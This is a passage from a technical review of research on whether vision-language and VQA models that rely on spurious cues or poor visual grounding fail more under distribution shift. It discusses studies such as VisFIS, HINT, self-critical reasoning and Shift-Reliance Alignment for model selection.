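The gap between 90 and 12.5 per cent is much larger than any measured with FPVG, but it does not show the effect of a shift, because the 4 million predictions mix familiar and shifted questions. When Ying and colleagues plotted the two separately, they found broadly the same trend in both, so faithful and plausible explanations are a sign of a correct answer on either kind of data. If bad reasons did more harm after a shift, the gap would be wider on the shifted questions, as it was in Reich and colleagues' experiment.

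The number of predictions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The two tests together contain about 43,000 questions, so 4 million predictions means nearly a hundred trained models answered each question. A hard question is probably hard for most of those models.

### Different questions and harder questions

Neither study asked the same questions before and after the shift. The 22-point loss among UpDn's badly grounded answers is therefore a difference in accuracy between two sets of questions, and doesn't show that any answer went from right to wrong. Accuracy among badly grounded answers could fall, for example, just because they include more open questions and fewer yes/no questions after the shift.

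Hard questions may also lead to answers that are both badly grounded and wrong. If a banana is tiny and half hidden, the detector may describe it poorly and the model may default to the usual answer, "yellow". The poor view would then cause both the bad grounding and the error. Ying and colleagues call their trends "not necessarily causal".

Difficulty can't explain why UpDn's gap grew from five points to 13 if it has the same effect in both tests. But difficulty can have a larger effect after the shift. When most bananas are yellow, guessing "yellow" gets many of the hard questions right, but this stops working when the common answer changes. The model then fails because it guessed, but training it to look at the banana would not have helped, because the picture didn't show the colour clearly enough.

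### Current models

No study seems to have directly compared well-grounded and badly grounded answers in current VLMs. This would require sorting a model's correct answers on the original data by whether the reasons behind them were sound, then checking how each group does when the data change. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do one part of this.

Some tests in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) deliver the evidence in stages over a conversation. An answer given before the relevant evidence appears can't be based on it, which makes badly grounded answers unusually easy to identify. Nearly three in ten correct answers came too early. Accuracy was 40.1 per cent when these answers counted as correct and 28.7 per cent when they didn't. Gemini-3.7-Flash had the largest gap, with 83.0 per cent of its answers correct but only 58.8 per cent both correct and grounded.

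*Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a model's answer agrees with its own visual grounding. When the large open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B had to answer first, its accuracy was 75.7 per cent, but consistency between its answers and grounding was only 11.1 per cent. Some of the inconsistency may reflect difficulty in expressing locations rather than the use of wrong evidence.

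Other studies test a model on the same question before and after a change. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) uses changes that should not affect the answer, such as moving the image by a few pixels or rewording the question. Answers that stayed the same were far more likely to be correct. But we can infer little about a model's reasons from stability, because a model that takes "yellow" from the question's wording will give the same answer however far the image moves.

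A more revealing edit changes the correct answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, gave the correct count for 138 of the ordinary pictures, but for 131 of those it gave the same, now incorrect, count for the edited version. Telling the model to count the legs, instead of asking how many there were, hardly helped, as it still repeated the original count in 120 of 132 cases.

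These pairs remove the objection about different questions. They also weaken the objection about difficulty. In about half of the cases where this model gave the usual count, Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier applied to the model's internal activity clearly favoured the true count at some intermediate layer. That activity therefore contained some information about the extra leg, at least in those cases.

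However, the evidence that the first answers had bad reasons is that they failed after the edit. To test whether bad reasons predict failure, Zhou and colleagues would have needed to label the answers before making the edit. Even then, 131 of the 138 answers failed, and the remaining seven would have been too few for a useful comparison.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the edited pictures in a similar set of 554 pairs. People got 97.5 per cent of these pictures right, so the pictures were not hard to see. Attention to the counted parts was 35.2 per cent higher for Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers than for its wrong ones, and 19.6 per cent higher for Gemma-3-4B's. The researchers measured this attention on the edited pictures, so it can't show whether the reason behind a correct answer to the original picture predicted the result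 on the edited one.

They also artificially increased the models' attention to the counted parts. Average accuracy on the edited pictures rose by only 3.3 points across 14 open models, even though they picked the best of 12 settings for each model. Where a model attends therefore seems to matter, but this intervention corrected only a small share of the errors.

Zhou and colleagues also sorted answers by whether they stayed the same as the pictures were increasingly blurred. On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects are in a picture, accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 per cent under the strongest blur, which hides even the outlines of objects. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3 per cent of those were correct. Blur doesn't change the correct answer, so an answer that never changes can't go from right to wrong, and this result therefore doesn't show that answers which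 ignore detail are robust. Zhou and colleagues attribute rises in this group's accuracy to selection.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. A VLM answers a question and explains its answer, an image editor alters the features the explanation cites, and the VLM answers again. The scoring scale includes a grade for right answers with wrong reasons. But the method starts from the reasons the model states, which may not be the ones it used. The grade also depends on how the model responds to the edited image, so a low grade can't independently predict failure on that image.

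## Across models, does reliance on wrong evidence predict failure on new data?

Within a model, badly grounded answers fail more often. Choosing between models, however, requires a measure of each model's reasons for its answers that can be taken on familiar data and predicts which models will fail on new data. Two studies have looked for such a measure across many models. Ying and colleagues found that general scores of good reasoning did not help predict which models would fail, while Mohammad and Younis found that reliance on a specific cue often predicted which models that cue would mislead.

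### The baseline to beat

Ordinary accuracy on familiar data can also predict how well a model will do on new data, and it is easier to measure than the model's reasons. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large networks, and tested each one on familiar and new data. For most of the shifts they tried, accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data almost perfectly. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, accuracy on the original explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new version. For 162 models that classified satellite images and were tested on later years, the figure was 98.4 per cent. The models were less accurate on the new data, but the drop was predictable.

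The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data is a straight line only on the probit scale, which converts 50 per cent to 0, 84.1 per cent to 1 and 97.7 per cent to 2. If the line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through the origin, a model with 97.7 per cent accuracy on familiar data drops from 2 to 1.4 on new data, which is 91.9 per cent. A model with 84.1 per cent drops from 1 to 0.7, which is 75.8 per cent. The more accurate model therefore stays ahead and loses fewer percentage points.

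Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift rescales the clouds and also moves their centres in some direction. For every classifier, it follows that

probit(new accuracy) = a × probit(familiar accuracy) + b × alignment

where a and b depend only on the clouds and the shift. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the movement, so it is negative when the shift works against what the classifier uses. If the direction is random, it is almost at right angles to any weights learned beforehand, and the last term nearly vanishes. Familiar accuracy then predicts everything.

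Alignment is a kind of reliance on whatever the shift changed. The theory therefore suggests that measuring reliance can help predict failure only when the shift changes something that some models use more than others, as in a test built to defeat a popular cue. Miller and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where an adversary chooses the direction of the shift after studying the models, the neat relation can disappear.

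"Accuracy on the Line" covers image classification and object pose estimation, but not VQA. It also reports that models pretrained on other data sometimes deviated from the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and every current VLM is pretrained on large amounts of such data.

### When familiar accuracy misleads

Camelyon17 was one of the exceptions. Its task is to decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and the new samples come from a different hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on the new one.

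In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on new data can even fall as accuracy on familiar data rises, for instance when a background goes with one class in the familiar data and another in the new data. They took ten networks that others had pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on data from the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer when they deliberately trained versions to rely on different features.

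The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. These versions had about the same accuracy on familiar data, but their accuracy on new data varied widely. So whether accuracy on familiar data is a good predictor depends partly on which models someone compares, and the same must be true of any measure of a model's reasons. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to differing extents, in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds.

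Errors in the training labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to classify satellite images in which a cue was correlated with the label. When the labels were clean, networks that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on new data. With enough wrong labels, this relation became negative, but only if training continued until the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

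### A hundred versions of one network

Ying and colleagues tested whether their scores for sufficiency, invariance and uncertainty could predict accuracy on new data better than accuracy on familiar questions does. They used 100 versions of UpDn trained on CLEVR-XAI, which has artificial pictures of simple shapes. They computed the scores on familiar questions only and used them to predict accuracy on a changing-priors split. For the combined predictors, they fitted a statistical model to 90 versions, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this with 10,000 random divisions.

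| Predictor, measured on familiar questions | Correlation with accuracy on shifted questions |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.333 |
| Invariance | 0.157 |
| Uncertainty | 0.021 |
| Accuracy | 0.863 |
| Accuracy and all three scores | 0.852 |
| Accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Adding the scores made the predictions slightly worse. This doesn't prove that the scores contain no information, because extra predictors can fit chance patterns in the 90 versions used for fitting that the other ten don't share. But even on those 90, where extra predictors can hardly hurt, the correlation rose only from 0.870 to 0.874. Adding average confidence did help, although it doesn't measure a model's reasons for its answers.

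Ying and colleagues repeated the analysis in three other settings, with 45 models in each. Adding the scores changed the correlation from 0.850 to 0.846 for UpDn on photographs with human relevance markings (VQA-HAT), from 0.898 to 0.859 for LXMERT on the artificial pictures, and from 0.859 to 0.875 on GQA-101k. Each test used only five models at a time, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from a difference of 0.016 in either direction. Sufficiency alone predicted better in these settings than in the main one, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.63, but it was still a much weaker predictor than plain accuracy.

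Part of the trouble may be that many of these models were trained on goals that closely resemble the scores. A high score is weaker evidence that a model answers for the right reasons when the model was trained for the property being measured. One version was trained to give the same output when irrelevant objects changed. Its invariance score of 93.1 was the best of the ten versions that Ying and colleagues compared in detail, but its accuracy on shifted questions was the worst, at 35.9 per cent, slightly below the normally trained version's 36.8. Another version, trained to give importance to the objects marked as relevant, had an invariance score of only 79.5 but reached 41.6 per cent accuracy on shifted questions.

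The models were also unusually alike. Within each setting, they shared an architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting points and training goals. The ten versions just mentioned averaged between 71.2 and 72.8 per cent on familiar questions, but between 35.9 and 43.8 per cent on shifted ones. Training methods that slightly improved familiar accuracy improved shifted accuracy much more, which is why such small differences in familiar accuracy predicted so well. Familiar accuracy may not predict as well for models of different designs.

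### Measuring reliance on one cue

Mohammad and Younis tested 40 open VLMs, with between half a billion and 14 billion parameters, on a single kind of question, "Is there a [object] in the image?" They took 100 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and edited them so that a cue suggested the wrong answer. A model's reliance on the cue is

reliance = P(wrong answer | misleading version) − P(wrong answer | matched control)

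averaged over the photographs. P is the probability that the model itself gives to the wrong answer, though counting yes and no answers instead ranks the models almost identically.

| Cue | Misleading version | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Scene context | Erase the keyboard from a desk with a mouse and a screen, and ask about a keyboard | Keep the same edited picture, but ask about something unrelated that isn't there, such as a giraffe |
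| Text that denies | Paste in a sentence saying that a visible object is absent | Paste in a sentence saying that it is present |
| Text on a label | Paste in the name of an absent object, and ask about that object | Paste in the name of an object that is present |

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.35 for the erased keyboard and 0.05 for the giraffe, its reliance on scene context is the difference, 0.30. Subtracting the giraffe probability removes error caused by a general tendency to say yes or by damage from the edit. Context reliance averaged 0.27 across thirty of the models.

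Erasing an object can leave traces, such as a shadow, and a model that responds to these traces is not relying on the scene. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 pictures. Excluding those pictures lowered average reliance to 0.23 but hardly changed the models' ranking.

This is a much more direct measure of a wrong reason than the scores of Ying and colleagues. It is also, in effect, a small test under distribution shift, because it counts errors on questions where the cue misleads. A model that fails on 100 such pictures would probably fail on 100 more made in the same way. Finding that the failures carry over to unedited photographs would be more interesting.

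### Which failures did reliance predict?

Mohammad and Younis tested this on three sets of real photographs. One has 558 questions about objects that a COCO scene suggests but doesn't contain. DASH-B has 1,341 web images collected because they led VLMs to report an absent object. SCAM has 1,162 photographs of objects, each with a handwritten sticker that names something else. The outcome was how often a model wrongly answered "yes" on the first two sets, and how much the stickers raised that rate on SCAM.

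They designed the method on 18 models and held out nine others. They fixed their predictions for the nine before testing any of those models. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a predictor ranks the models in exactly the order of their failures.

| Predictor | COCO, 18 models | DASH-B, 30 models | DASH-B, nine held out | Stickers, 30 models | Stickers, nine held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
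| Reliance on the matching cue | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Tendency to say yes | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Reliance, with that tendency held fixed | 0.77 | 0.47 | −0.03 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Error on familiar objects that are present | −0.55 | −0.52 | −0.92 | −0.08 | −0.42 |

The sticker result is the best evidence so far that reliance on a cue predicts which models will fail. Mohammad and Younis measured this reliance with labels pasted onto COCO pictures, and their measure ranked nine unfamiliar models almost perfectly by how badly real stickers misled them. The correlation was 0.93, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.58 to 1.00. Nine models is a small sample, and six of them share one architecture.

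The DASH-B result is much weaker. A model that readily answers yes will often report absent objects whether or not the scene makes them likely, and this tendency alone ranked the nine held-out models better than reliance did. The correlation with reliance vanished when this tendency was held fixed. Mohammad and Younis warn that such a calculation is fragile with nine models, and among all 30 models a correlation of 0.47 remained after the same adjustment.

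The last row of the table is a rough version of the familiar-accuracy baseline, and the relationship is the reverse of what that baseline predicts. Models that missed fewer of the objects in familiar pictures reported more absent ones, because answering yes readily reduces misses but increases false reports. Mohammad and Younis ranked 18 models by their errors on ordinary questions about random objects, and again by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested. The two rankings were almost unrelated (−0.15), far from the straight-line relationships that Miller and colleagues found. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the second ranking counts only wrong yes answers, so a model that always said no would come first.

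On the COCO questions, five of six methods that use each model's confidence on the test images were better predictors than reliance, with correlations of up to 0.88. Those methods require running every model on the new data, while measuring reliance does not.

### Reliance on one cue says little about another

Across the 18 models, those that relied more on text denying an object did not tend to rely more on scene context. The correlation between the two was −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20. This sample therefore shows no sign of a general tendency to rely on wrong evidence, but it is too small to rule one out.

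Models that relied more on sentences denying an object tended to fail less under SCAM's stickers, which name an object (correlation −0.50), even though both are text. A model might well be misled by "there is no cup here" but ignore the word "cup" on a label.

Mohammad and Younis also asked the models to name the object in a few words, and reliance in these free-text answers was unrelated to reliance in yes/no answers (a correlation of −0.02). Free-text reliance did predict the damage from real stickers, with a correlation of 0.79 across ten models that weren't among the original 30. Adding it to ordinary error predicted how the models ranked by accuracy under stickers better than clean accuracy did (0.85 against 0.70). This test comes closest to the comparison that Ying and colleagues made, and here measuring reliance did improve the prediction.

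Low reliance isn't always a virtue. LLaVA-1.5 resisted the pasted labels because it couldn't read them.

### Using reliance to choose a model

Mohammad and Younis then built a rule for selecting models, Shift-Reliance Alignment (SRA). For each cue, it multiplies a model's reliance on that cue by the estimated share of questions in the new data where the cue is misleading. It adds these products to the model's error on familiar questions and picks the model with the lowest total. This is the straight-line error formula from earlier, with measured values.

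The share of misleading questions has to come from a separate detector, which makes mistakes. If q is the proportion of questions it flags, the correction is

estimated share = (q − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

On COCO, the detector flagged 37.7 per cent of misleading questions and 21.3 per cent of the others. If it flags 34.4 per cent of a new set, the estimated share of misleading questions is (34.4 − 21.3)/(37.7 − 21.3), or about 80 per cent. Because the denominator is only 16.4 points, an error of two points in the percentage flagged changes the estimate by about 12 points. On six new COCO test sets with a true share of 80 per cent, the estimates ranged from 59 to 100 per cent. Calibrating the detectors took 650 to 1,200 labelled questions from each collection, so the method needs some labels from the new data, but it does not require running the candidate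 models on that data.

The main test used new photographs from two other collections, Objects365 and OpenImages, and 80 per cent of its questions were misleading. Mohammad and Younis fixed the 21 candidate models, the rule and its predictions before downloading any image. The model chosen by familiar error was wrong on 30.4 per cent of the questions, and the model chosen by SRA was wrong on 18.8 per cent. The interval for the reduction runs from 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points.

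That gain is large, but it comes from a single pair of models. On all eight misleading test sets, selecting by familiar error gave InternVL3-14B and selecting by SRA gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B. InternVL3-14B was also an unusually bad choice, since picking a model at random would have given an average error of 28.3 per cent on OpenImages and 25.4 per cent on Objects365. A much simpler rule would have picked the same model as SRA. POPE, an older set of yes/no questions, includes a part about absent objects that often appear in such scenes, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the fewest wrong yeses there. On these two collections, an existing test of the same cue was therefore as good as editing photographs for choosing between models.

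The simple rule did worse elsewhere because it always makes the same choice. Over 78 test sets of many kinds, the model it selected had an average error 4.4 points above the best candidate's, compared with 2.2 points when selecting by SRA and 4.6 when selecting by familiar error. SRA and familiar error led to different choices on 29 of 87 test sets, and the SRA choice was more accurate on 27 of them. Many of these sets draw on the same collections and the same few models, so 27 out of 29 is weaker evidence than it would be if the sets were independent.

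### The failed prediction on COCO

Mohammad and Younis made the same prediction for new COCO photographs, and it failed. Using SRA again meant replacing InternVL3-14B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the errors were 6.4 and 6.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A follow-up analysis looked for the reason for the COCO results. About 70 per cent of the misleading COCO questions were so easy that all 21 models got them right, compared with 31 per cent on OpenImages and 35 to 41 per cent on Objects365. Read as a prediction of error, the SRA score averaged 35.2 per cent on the COCO test sets, but the actual error averaged 7.7 per cent. The formula treats misleading questions as equally harmful wherever they appear, but on COCO they did much less harm than the edited pictures had implied. InternVL3-14B was only 3 to 5 points worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on COCO's misleading questions,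 compared with 15 to 17 points on the other collections, and it did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about objects that were present.

The prediction did not work best on COCO, even though Mohammad and Younis had measured reliance on that collection. The models may have seen COCO photographs in pretraining, which could make the COCO questions easier, but they didn't test this. A detector can count how often a scene suggests the wrong answer without measuring how strongly it suggests it.

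How often this matters depends on the use. Only 6.7 per cent of the questions people wrote about COCO objects for the second VQA dataset were misleading in this sense. People seldom ask about a keyboard that isn't there, but a safety inspector working through a checklist does, and Mohammad and Younis have that kind of use in mind.

### Varying how often the cue misleads

Because the best model can change with the share of misleading questions, Mohammad and Younis built CueDial, which varies that share from 0 to 50 per cent and keeps everything else as steady as possible. In each set, half the yes-or-no questions have one answer, and no cue misleads on them. The other half have the opposite answer and are either misleading or neutral. At a share of 25 per cent, a set of 200 has 100 questions in the first half, and 50 misleading and 50 neutral questions in the second. Raising the share replaces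 neutral questions with misleading ones without changing the balance of yes and no answers, so a model can't gain just by saying no more often.

CueDial has eight groups of questions, each with one cue and one source of images. The table shows how far the model chosen by each selection rule fell behind the best of 30 models, on average, at the share that was worst for that rule.

| Cue and images | Familiar error | SRA | Average confidence on the new data |
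|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, COCO | 2.2 points | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Scene, LVIS | 8.8 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Scene, OpenImages | 9.6 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Scene, Objects365 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Denying text, AMBER | 16.7 | 1.3 | 31.5 |
| Denying text, COCO | 25.9 | 2.7 | 43.4 |
| Real stickers, SCAM | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Stickers pasted digitally | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

Knowing which models rely on the cue helped greatly in predicting failure on text that denies an object. Confidence was a very poor guide there, because the misled models stayed confident (0.86 on average, against 0.94 on clean pictures). However, this test favours SRA because it resembles the edits used to measure reliance. For scene context, SRA did only slightly better than familiar error, even though it received the true share of misleading questions instead of an estimate, and on COCO it again did worse.

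In the sticker rows, reliance predicted the effect of stickers very well, yet choosing a model by SRA worked no better than choosing by familiar error. This is because SRA adds the predicted harm from the cue to the model's error on familiar COCO objects, which was unrelated to its error on SCAM's photographs, with or without stickers. Reliance on a wrong cue can therefore predict how much accuracy a model loses without predicting which model will be most accurate.

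### Why do the two studies disagree?

The correlations of 0.333 and 0.93 are not directly comparable because the two studies used different outcomes and baselines. Ying and colleagues predicted overall accuracy and tested what their scores added to accuracy on familiar data as a predictor. Mohammad and Younis mostly report correlations with wrong "yes" answers on questions chosen because the cue misleads, and they held fixed the tendency to say yes. Some of the disagreement would probably disappear if both studies used the same outcome and baseline, but at least three differences would remain.

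Ying and colleagues tested whether a model uses the relevant objects and ignores all the others, but their shift changed which answers went with a question's opening words. A model could therefore ignore every irrelevant object and still rely on the wording. Mohammad and Younis measured reliance on the cue that the new data made misleading. Their results suggest that matching the measure to the shift is important, since reliance on the wrong kind of text was not a useful predictor. They also compared the two approaches on Waterbirds with ten models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, reliance weighted by the cues that changed predicted the models' losses with a score of 0.73, compared with 0.45 for each model's average reliance and 0.31 for clean accuracy. This favours the matched measure, but the evidence comes from four artificial test sets made with the same kinds of edit.

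The studies also compared different sorts of models. Ying and colleagues compared many copies of one network at a time, while Mohammad and Younis compared VLMs of many sizes from many developers, which can differ more in what they rely on. This can't be the whole explanation, because context reliance still predicted reports of absent COCO objects when Mohammad and Younis looked only at differences within families of related models (0.78). But members of a family still differ in size and version, unlike the copies of UpDn.

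Finally, the shifts differed, and results from one shift often fail to carry over to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one test of misleading cues can do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the test that most resembles the problem at hand. On COCO, however, the prediction failed even though the cue, the questions and the share of misleading questions were the same as on OpenImages.

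None of these studies tests the three explanations against each other. The match between cue and shift has the most direct support, but none of the studies measured both general scores and cue-specific reliance on the same set of models and then tested those models under the same shift.

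## Does training a model to use the right evidence make it more robust?

Trained models differ in so many ways that comparing them can hardly show whether relying on the wrong evidence causes their failures. A more direct test is to train one model further to rely on the relevant part of the image and see whether it then does better under distribution shift. But further training also changes the model in other ways, so an improvement may not come from using better evidence. Two early methods raised accuracy on a shifted test by 7 to 10 points, and other researchers later got the same improvement by directing the model to random parts of the image.

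### Pushing a model towards the marked regions

Ordinary training tells a model which answer is correct, but not which part of the image shows it. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, added this information for about 6 per cent of the training questions. They took the VQA-HAT records of where people had sharpened a blurred image, and scored each detected object by

human importance = marking inside the box / (marking inside + marking outside)

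where both markings are averages over the area. If the marking averages 0.8 over the banana and 0.2 over the rest of the picture, the banana scores 0.8.

The model's importance score for an object is a gradient that measures how sensitive the correct answer is to that object. For each pair of objects that these scores rank in the opposite order from people, HINT adds a penalty equal to the difference between the two scores. If people rank a banana above a tablecloth, but the model's scores are 0.1 for the banana and 0.4 for the tablecloth, the penalty is 0.3. Training reduces it by making the answer more sensitive to the banana or less sensitive to the tablecloth. The usual training on correct answers continues at the same time.

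UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP, the changing-priors split, rose from 39.5 to 46.7 per cent with HINT. The rank correlation between the model's importance scores and people's rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still weak.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the same penalty to UpDn's attention weights, which left accuracy at 39.4 per cent. They argued that a model can attend to the right object and still ignore it in later layers. In their tests, the effect of hiding an object correlated more strongly with gradients (0.48) than with attention (0.10). Early experiments by Ying and colleagues also suggested that training UpDn's attention weights directly doesn't work well, and they did not pursue the approach.

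*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) addresses a different failure. When asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", the more common answer in training, although the object that most influenced this answer was a banana. Wu and Mooney therefore used two penalties. The first applies if the correct answer is more sensitive to some unmarked object than to the most influential marked one. The second considers up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one, and penalises each that is more sensitive to that marked object than the correct answer is. The training is meant to make the banana influence the answer "banana" more than it influences "hot dog".

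Before self-critical training, a wrong answer was more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was on 35.5 per cent of VQA-CP questions. After training, this fell to 19.6 per cent, and accuracy rose from 39.7 to 49.5 per cent. The marked objects came from explanations that people had written for about 5 per cent of the dataset. When Wu and Mooney used the objects named in the question or its answer instead, accuracy reached 48.5 per cent, even though these included only 57 per cent of the objects from the explanations. In hindsight, this was an early sign that the exact choice of objects mattered little.

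The gains also came mostly from one type of question.

| Training of UpDn | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as measured for HINT | 45.2 | 12.0 | 43.0 | 39.5 |
| HINT | 67.3 | 10.6 | 45.9 | 46.7 |
| Normal, as measured for self-critical reasoning | 42.7 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 39.7 |
| Self-critical reasoning | 72.4 | 10.9 | 48.0 | 49.5 |

Accuracy rose by 22 and 30 points on yes/no questions, but by only two or three on "other" questions. Teney and colleagues later showed that guessing without the image, and favouring whichever answer was less common in training, scores 83 per cent on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP, so a large gain on those questions is poor evidence that a model has learned to use the image.

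### The same gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods with deliberately bad guidance. One version reversed the human scores, so training pushed the model towards whatever people had found unimportant. Another gave each object a fixed random score, and a third drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs, on VQA-CP and on the ordinary split of the same dataset.

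| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP | Self-critical, VQA-CP | HINT, ordinary split | Self-critical, ordinary split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant, from human annotations | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

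On VQA-CP, the four versions of each method scored within 0.2 points of one another, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each bad version and its human-guided counterpart were both right or both wrong on 90 to 92 per cent of the questions. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because even normal UpDn matched the human-guided versions on 84 to 86 per cent.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Both methods lowered UpDn's accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions, from 84.0 per cent to between 69.6 and 75.9. A model that fits those questions less closely also loses some of what it learned about which answers are common. This raises accuracy on VQA-CP, where the common answers change between training and test, and lowers it on the ordinary split, where they stay the same.

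To test this explanation, they invented a penalty unrelated to the images. The penalty pushed the model to give every possible answer, including the correct one, a score of zero on a fixed 1 per cent of the training questions. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose to 48.9 per cent, as high as with HINT.

The human annotations improved grounding a little, without any benefit to accuracy after the shift. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the object that most influenced it was among the three most relevant ones. By this standard, 29.8 per cent of correct answers were properly grounded with human-guided HINT and 19.8 per cent with human-guided self-critical reasoning. Both figures were higher than with bad guidance. The two methods train the same gradients that the measure uses, so the improvement may partly reflect training for the measure.

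These results mean that higher accuracy after a shift is not enough to show that a training method gave a model better reasons, though better grounding could still help. The method's developers also have to show that the model's use of evidence improved, and that the accuracy gain disappears when they supply the wrong evidence.

### The four objectives of VisFIS

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS with that control in mind. It adds four objectives to ordinary training on correct answers:

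- **Sufficiency.** The model should give the correct answer when it has only the important objects, for example "green" from the green banana alone.
- **Uncertainty.** With only unimportant objects, it should spread its probability evenly over all possible answers. If there were four answers, each should get 25 per cent.
- **Invariance.** The importance scores of unimportant objects should be zero, so training penalises the sum of their sizes.
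- **Alignment.** The model's importance scores should match the annotated ones in their proportions. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. If the annotations give the banana 1 and the cloth 0, and the model gives them 0.8 and 0.6, the similarity is 0.8.

The first two objectives require the model to answer with some of its input hidden, and the other two act on gradients. Ying and colleagues were surprised that plain gradients worked better here than importance scores computed by hiding objects.

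The table gives accuracy on familiar questions, then on shifted ones. The "Random objects hidden" version was trained, without any annotations, to answer correctly when part of the input is missing.

| Training | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, GQA-101k | UpDn, VQA-HAT | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.4 → 36.8 | 51.8 → 31.8 | 37.5 → 28.8 | 86.9 → 73.8 |
| Random objects hidden | 71.7 → 39.1 | 51.6 → 31.7 | 38.0 → 29.3 | 86.5 → 73.5 |
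| VisFIS | 72.8 → 43.8 | 54.8 → 34.9 | 38.8 → 31.2 | 87.4 → 74.8 |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 69.7 → 33.3 | 49.8 → 29.9 | 37.2 → 27.5 | 85.8 → 71.8 |

On the artificial images of CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS raised UpDn's accuracy on shifted questions from 36.8 to 43.8 per cent. With random annotations, accuracy fell to 33.3 per cent, so the content of the annotations mattered here.

However, the 10.5-point difference between correct and random annotations overstates the benefit of the correct ones. Random annotations harm the model in VisFIS because they train it to answer from objects that don't contain the answer. Random hiding is a more neutral comparison, since it also trains the model on incomplete input but doesn't train it to treat the wrong objects as important. VisFIS scored higher than random hiding by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.2 on GQA-101k and 1.9 on VQA-HAT.

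The gain was largest on CLEVR-XAI, where the annotations are exact because they come from the program that generated the images. VQA-HAT's annotations come from people and are less precise. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this only suggests that more exact annotations lead to larger gains.

Ying and colleagues also retested HINT and self-critical reasoning on these splits. Compared with normal training, the two methods changed UpDn's accuracy on shifted questions by between −1.4 and +1.2 points, and neither significantly outperformed the better version trained without annotations. These splits are milder than VQA-CP, and the researchers left out VQA-HAT's yes/no questions. The methods' earlier large gains did not appear here, which fits the explanation of Shrestha and colleagues.

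### Which objective helped, and did the gap close?

Each objective alone improved UpDn's accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions. Alignment added 4.8 points, sufficiency 4.1, invariance 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5. All four together added 7.0 points, much less than the sum of their separate gains, so they presumably correct some of the same errors.

It is odd that the uncertainty objective added the least. Of the objectives, it most directly penalises guessing, such as answering "yellow" without seeing the banana. Because the shift changed which answers are common, one would expect this penalty to protect the model best.

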